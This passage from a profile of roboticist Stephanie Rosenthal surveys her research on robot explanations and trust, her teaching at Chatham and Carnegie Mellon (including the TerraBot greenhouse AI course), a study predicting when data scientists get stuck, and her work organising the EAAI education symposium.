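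The extra trust may not have been deserved. The robot entered a forbidden square in two of each participant's three runs, so people who relaxed because it was "programmed to avoid" those squares were relying on a poor guide to its behaviour. This did little harm here, since participants in both groups reported errors quickly and accurately. The explanation may also have made the errors look worse, because people who know what a robot is supposed to do can tell when it has failed. People who had received the explanation rated the robot as malfunctioning significantly more after an error than people who saw an error-free run. The ratings of people who saw an error without an explanation fell in between.

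Other researchers have found that explanations affect questionnaire answers. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) reports an experiment in which the explainability of a robot's behaviour significantly affected people's acceptance of the robot, their trust in its performance and their moral trust in it, but had no significant effect on their anxiety. The lack of an effect in Rosenthal and Carter's questionnaires may therefore have more to do with their one-clause explanation than with explanations in general.

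### Routes, delays and refusals

Rosenthal and Carter suggested trying other explanations, such as the landmarks a robot will pass or the turns it will make. Rosenthal, Peerat Vichivanives and Carter took up the subject in *The Impact of Route Descriptions on Human Expectations for Robot Navigation* (2022). Judging by the title, they had shifted their focus from trust to expectations. Expectations are arguably a better test of an explanation than trust, because an accurate description of an unreliable robot ought to make people trust it less.

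Expectations are harder to manage when a robot works for several people, since a sensible schedule for the group can look like poor service to the person who has to wait. In a 2022 conference paper, Carter, Hiatt and Rosenthal studied how a robot's task order and motive affect people's perceptions of it. They followed it with a 2024 journal article, written with Vichivanives and Ruijia Xing, about a robot that interleaves tasks for multiple users. The motive is relevant to explanation because the robot would have to give it if the person waiting asked why they had to wait.

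Hunt (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested a higher-stakes case. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Their trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but recovered better over time if it did.

The timing is almost the reverse of what Rosenthal and Carter found, where the explanation made a difference only at first. One possible reason is that the two explanations gave different kinds of information. Rosenthal and Carter's participants were told in advance what the robot was meant to do, which they could soon learn by watching. Hunt's participants needed to know why the robot had refused, which is much harder to work out from its behaviour alone.

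## What has Rosenthal taught, and what has the teaching work produced?

Rosenthal also discussed explanations in an interview about teaching, Chatham University's *Applied Data Science Analytics and Stephanie Rosenthal, PhD*. In computer security, Rosenthal said, experts often monitor networks by hand because they don't trust an AI system to make the right decision. Rosenthal argued that good explanations would help people trust such systems, but the experiment with Carter found little support for this idea. According to the interview, Rosenthal was an assistant professor of applied data analytics at Chatham, although the dates of the post remain unconfirmed.

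### The data science major

Rosenthal taught in Chatham's Applied Data Science Analytics major, which covered both data science and analytics. Very roughly, Rosenthal said, analytics means running statistics on data, while data science means collecting, formatting and visualizing it. The major was meant to prepare students for jobs in marketing, travel, consulting and school systems as well as at large technology companies.

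At the time of the interview, Rosenthal was teaching research methods and an introduction to programming. Rosenthal had learned to program from a gym teacher, who explained how to write code but not why it worked, and wanted the Chatham course to teach students why. Rosenthal was also due to teach a capstone seminar for business courses with Rachel Chung, the director of Chatham's business programs. One plan was for management information systems students to help food studies students open a coffee lab.

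Rosenthal was also developing a system to collect data on campus. Students were researching where it should go, what it should do and how to market it, and students in the major would later analyse its data in class. They would then have some idea of how the data was produced, which is rare with ready-made datasets. It is unconfirmed whether the system went into use.

In 2020 Rosenthal and Chung published *A Data Science Major: Building Skills and Confidence*, which dblp lists as a seven-page paper at SIGCSE, a computer science education conference. The paper is very probably about Chatham, since both authors had taught there and Rosenthal had worked on a major of this kind, but no source explicitly confirms this. The order of the courses, how Rosenthal and Chung measured skills and confidence, and their results are also unconfirmed.

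Chatham still offers a bachelor's degree in the subject. Chatham University's *Data Science Analytics* describes a program that combines computing, statistics and business, with courses including cybersecurity and an introduction to data science. It is unclear how much of this dates from Rosenthal's time there.

### A greenhouse instead of a robot

At Carnegie Mellon, Rosenthal and Simmons wanted to teach advanced undergraduates how to combine AI techniques into one system that works in the physical world. In early 2019, they looked at other universities' courses and found mostly graduate courses on mobile robots and self-driving cars. Those courses spent time on how robots move and work out their location, time that Rosenthal and Simmons wanted to spend on AI. They considered smart homes, traffic control and network security, but decided the equipment would be too much for them, especially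 with several teams working at once.

They chose an automated greenhouse after seeing one designed at MIT. Greenhouses are self-contained and simple to copy, and it's easy to see whether the plants are thriving. Greenhouses also keep running. Simmons told Spice that most of the alternatives were robots, which were very unlikely to work for two weeks at a time.

The course's greenhouse, called the TerraBot, is a 10-gallon fish tank with a water pump, grow lights and fans. It has a camera and sensors for temperature, humidity, light, soil moisture and the water level in the reservoir. Each TerraBot costs about $400. Students grow radishes, which nearly always do well, and lettuce, which needs more precise conditions and so shows which programs are better.

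Plants grow too slowly for students to debug their programs by watching them, so the course also has a simulator. It can run through days of growth in minutes, and its plants turn yellow and droop when treated badly. A program written for the simulator can run on the real greenhouse because both use the same interface.

Students start with a simple program that runs the greenhouse badly, and improve it through seven assignments.

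| Assignment | Work | What students do |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | Individual | Connect the program to the sensors and equipment, and compare a design that only reacts with one that also plans |
| Finite state machines | Individual | Rewrite the program's if/else rules as a set of states with conditions for moving between them |
| Computer vision | Group | Pick out the plants in camera images and judge their growth and health |
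| Sensor modelling | Individual | Train models to predict temperature and humidity |
| Execution monitoring | Group | Adjust the lights to reach a daily target, smooth noisy humidity readings and diagnose faulty parts |
| Explainability | Individual | Generate reasons for what the program did or did not do |
| Scheduling | Group | Plan when each task can use the lights, fans and pump |

The explainability assignment goes further than the 2016 verbalization algorithm, which could describe CoBot's route but not the cause of a delay. A student's program explains why the pump came on by searching the logs and listing the state changes that led to it. It explains how the pump could come on by searching possible sensor readings until it finds a sequence that would start the pump. Explaining why the pump did not come on is the hardest, because the program has to reason about events that never happened.

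Other parts of the course overlap with Rosenthal's research. One lecture covers ways to collect more data, especially from people, when a system is uncertain, and the latest version of the course taught POMDPs. Another class covers the ethics of autonomous systems, and in another, students design a home care assistant that an elderly person would trust.

### Grades and lessons from the greenhouse

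Twice a semester, teams of three leave their programs to run a greenhouse for two weeks. The second time, the teams lose marks for restarting the program and get only 1.5 litres of water.

If the lettuce dies, the effect on a student's grade is limited, because the two growing periods and the presentations that follow them count for only 10%, and part of that depends on what students learned from the results. The seven assignments count for 50%, two exams for 25%, two testing exercises for 10%, and evaluations by teammates for 5%. The exams ask students to apply the course to an unfamiliar system. Rosenthal and Simmons keep secret some of the tests they use to grade the assignments, so students have an incentive to write their own.

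Getting students to test properly was a persistent problem. In the first two years, some programs failed to turn the pump off after a sensor broke or gave noisy readings. Students were reluctant to run the simulator for the hours or days needed to expose bugs that appear late in a run, and they were afraid of breaking the real greenhouses. In response, Rosenthal and Simmons added two lectures on testing and a week-long group assignment. Students now write automatic checks, such as checking that the lights go off every night or that the pump never runs for more than ten seconds.

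In the autumn of 2020, when students worked remotely, faulty moisture sensors affected every team, even those with good code. During the second growing period, the sensors showed plenty of water even though most teams had never watered their plants. The instructors let students make one adjustment to keep the plants alive, such as setting a maximum number of days between waterings regardless of the sensor readings. Watering remained the hardest task, and in 2022 Rosenthal and Simmons tried weighing the tray of plants instead of relying on moisture sensors.

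The goal of the course was to build systems that could run for weeks without human intervention, which is almost the opposite of symbiotic autonomy. In practice the greenhouses still needed people, but many students in the first two years never checked on their programs, so from 2021 each program had to email its team a daily report. Several teams found bugs this way, including repeated photographs and wrong plant heights. CoBot emailed people when it was stuck, but a daily report can also reveal a fault that the program has not detected.

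Students rated the course 4.8 out of 5 in 2021, when only nine took it. They reported spending an average of 6.5 hours a week on assignments, plus three hours in lectures. The ratings don't show whether they learned more than they would have from a robotics course. Enrolment is somewhat stronger evidence of the course's appeal, since it rose to 28 in 2022 after classes of 13, 11 and 9.

Some students wanted more theory and a closer link between lectures and homework. They also asked for more time with the hardware and a third growing period. Rosenthal and Simmons were pleased by the last request but thought it would be hard to meet, because students need time between growing periods to improve their programs.

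It is unconfirmed whether Rosenthal taught other courses at Carnegie Mellon.

### Watching data scientists work

While teaching the greenhouse course, Rosenthal and Simmons also studied how data scientists get stuck. People building a predictive model often repeat one step, such as choosing which variables to use, long after it has stopped helping. Most earlier research on the problem relied on interviews. In *DSWorkFlow*, Mash, Rosenthal and Simmons (2021) developed a way to record the work as it happened. JPMorgan Chase and the US Department of Defense provided some of the funding.

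Their software works with Jupyter Notebooks, documents in which data scientists write code in separate cells and run them in any order. The notebook numbers each run but keeps only the latest number for each cell. If someone runs cells A, B, A and B, the finished notebook shows a 3 beside A and a 4 beside B, with no trace of the first two runs. The software saves a copy every two seconds, so it can recover the earlier runs and any code later changed or deleted.

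It then sorts the code into nine kinds of action, such as visualizing data, selecting variables, training a model and evaluating it. This lets researchers see when two people did the same thing with different code. Audio and screen recordings also capture what people said they were thinking and anything they looked up elsewhere.

Mash and colleagues tested the system on seven master's students in data science. Each student had 90 minutes for each of three tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a customer would leave a telephone company, and whether it would rain the next day in Australia. The students thought aloud as they worked. The researchers used the recordings to label the moments when someone was stuck, then trained a model to predict those moments from the notebook data alone.

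In the first results, the model caught a relatively large share of the moments when people were stuck but also raised many false alarms. A tool that used the model to offer help would often interrupt people who were making progress. Rosenthal's doctoral research had dealt with a similar problem, robots bothering people with questions.

In 2022, a short paper by Mash, Oryol and colleagues, *Predicting Data Scientist Stuckness During the Development of Machine Learning Classifiers*, followed up on the prediction problem. According to its abstract in the programme for VL/HCC 2022, a symposium on programming and human-centred computing, the algorithm did well enough to suggest that such predictions could work under real conditions. The algorithm's final accuracy is unconfirmed.

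The 2021 test had only seven students, and its conditions were quite different from everyday use. The researchers gave the students simplified commands so that they would not lose time looking up how to use the standard software libraries. This was sensible for studying modelling decisions, but it removed a common reason for getting stuck, which a tool for everyday use would also have to address.

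Rosenthal and Chung presented another paper at the same symposium, *The Role of Expertise on Insight Generation from Visualization Sequences*. Chung had by then moved to the College of William & Mary and has doctorates in psychology and management information systems, according to William & Mary's *Rachel Chung*. Judging by the title, the study examined how expertise affects what people learn from a series of charts, but its method and results are unconfirmed.

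### Work for other AI teachers

Rosenthal also helped run the February 2024 EAAI symposium in Vancouver, the main meeting for people who teach AI. Rosenthal and Marion Neumann of Washington University in St. Louis were program co-chairs, and Rosenthal was one of three chairs of the main track. EAAI (2023) called for research papers and experience reports on designing AI courses, building teaching tools and mentoring students. The programme from EAAI (2024) includes talks on using large language models to write quizzes and on detecting code assignments written by AI.

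Norouzi, who had also been a main track chair, became Rosenthal's co-chair for 2025. Their call listed three tracks (the main track, resources for schools, and model assignments), down from five the year before. It had no separate tracks for research on AI tools for education or for mentored undergraduate research. EAAI gives no reason for the change.

Rosenthal also co-wrote *Model AI Assignments 2024*, a two-page paper by twelve authors that presents five assignments for other teachers to reuse. Rosenthal and Claire Wong contributed a set of animal cards for teaching classification, the task of sorting examples into categories. The activity is "unplugged", meaning students do it without a computer. To give an invented example, students might use one set of cards to work out a rule that separates birds from mammals, then find that the rule misclassifies a bat or a penguin. A machine-learning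 program can fail in the same way when it is given examples unlike those it learned from.

Neumann and Rosenthal wrote the other education publication from 2024, a five-page article in the magazine *AI Matters*, with four participants in a program for new AI educators. The four had presented their ideas at the Vancouver symposium, so Neumann and Rosenthal probably contributed mainly as organisers and editors. Three of the talks were about large language models: Rachel Lugo's on learning by reverse engineering in schools, Shira Wein's on the models' place in computer science coursework, and William Agnew's on working out their uses and limitations together. Justin Stevens spoke about using analogies to make AI easier to teach.
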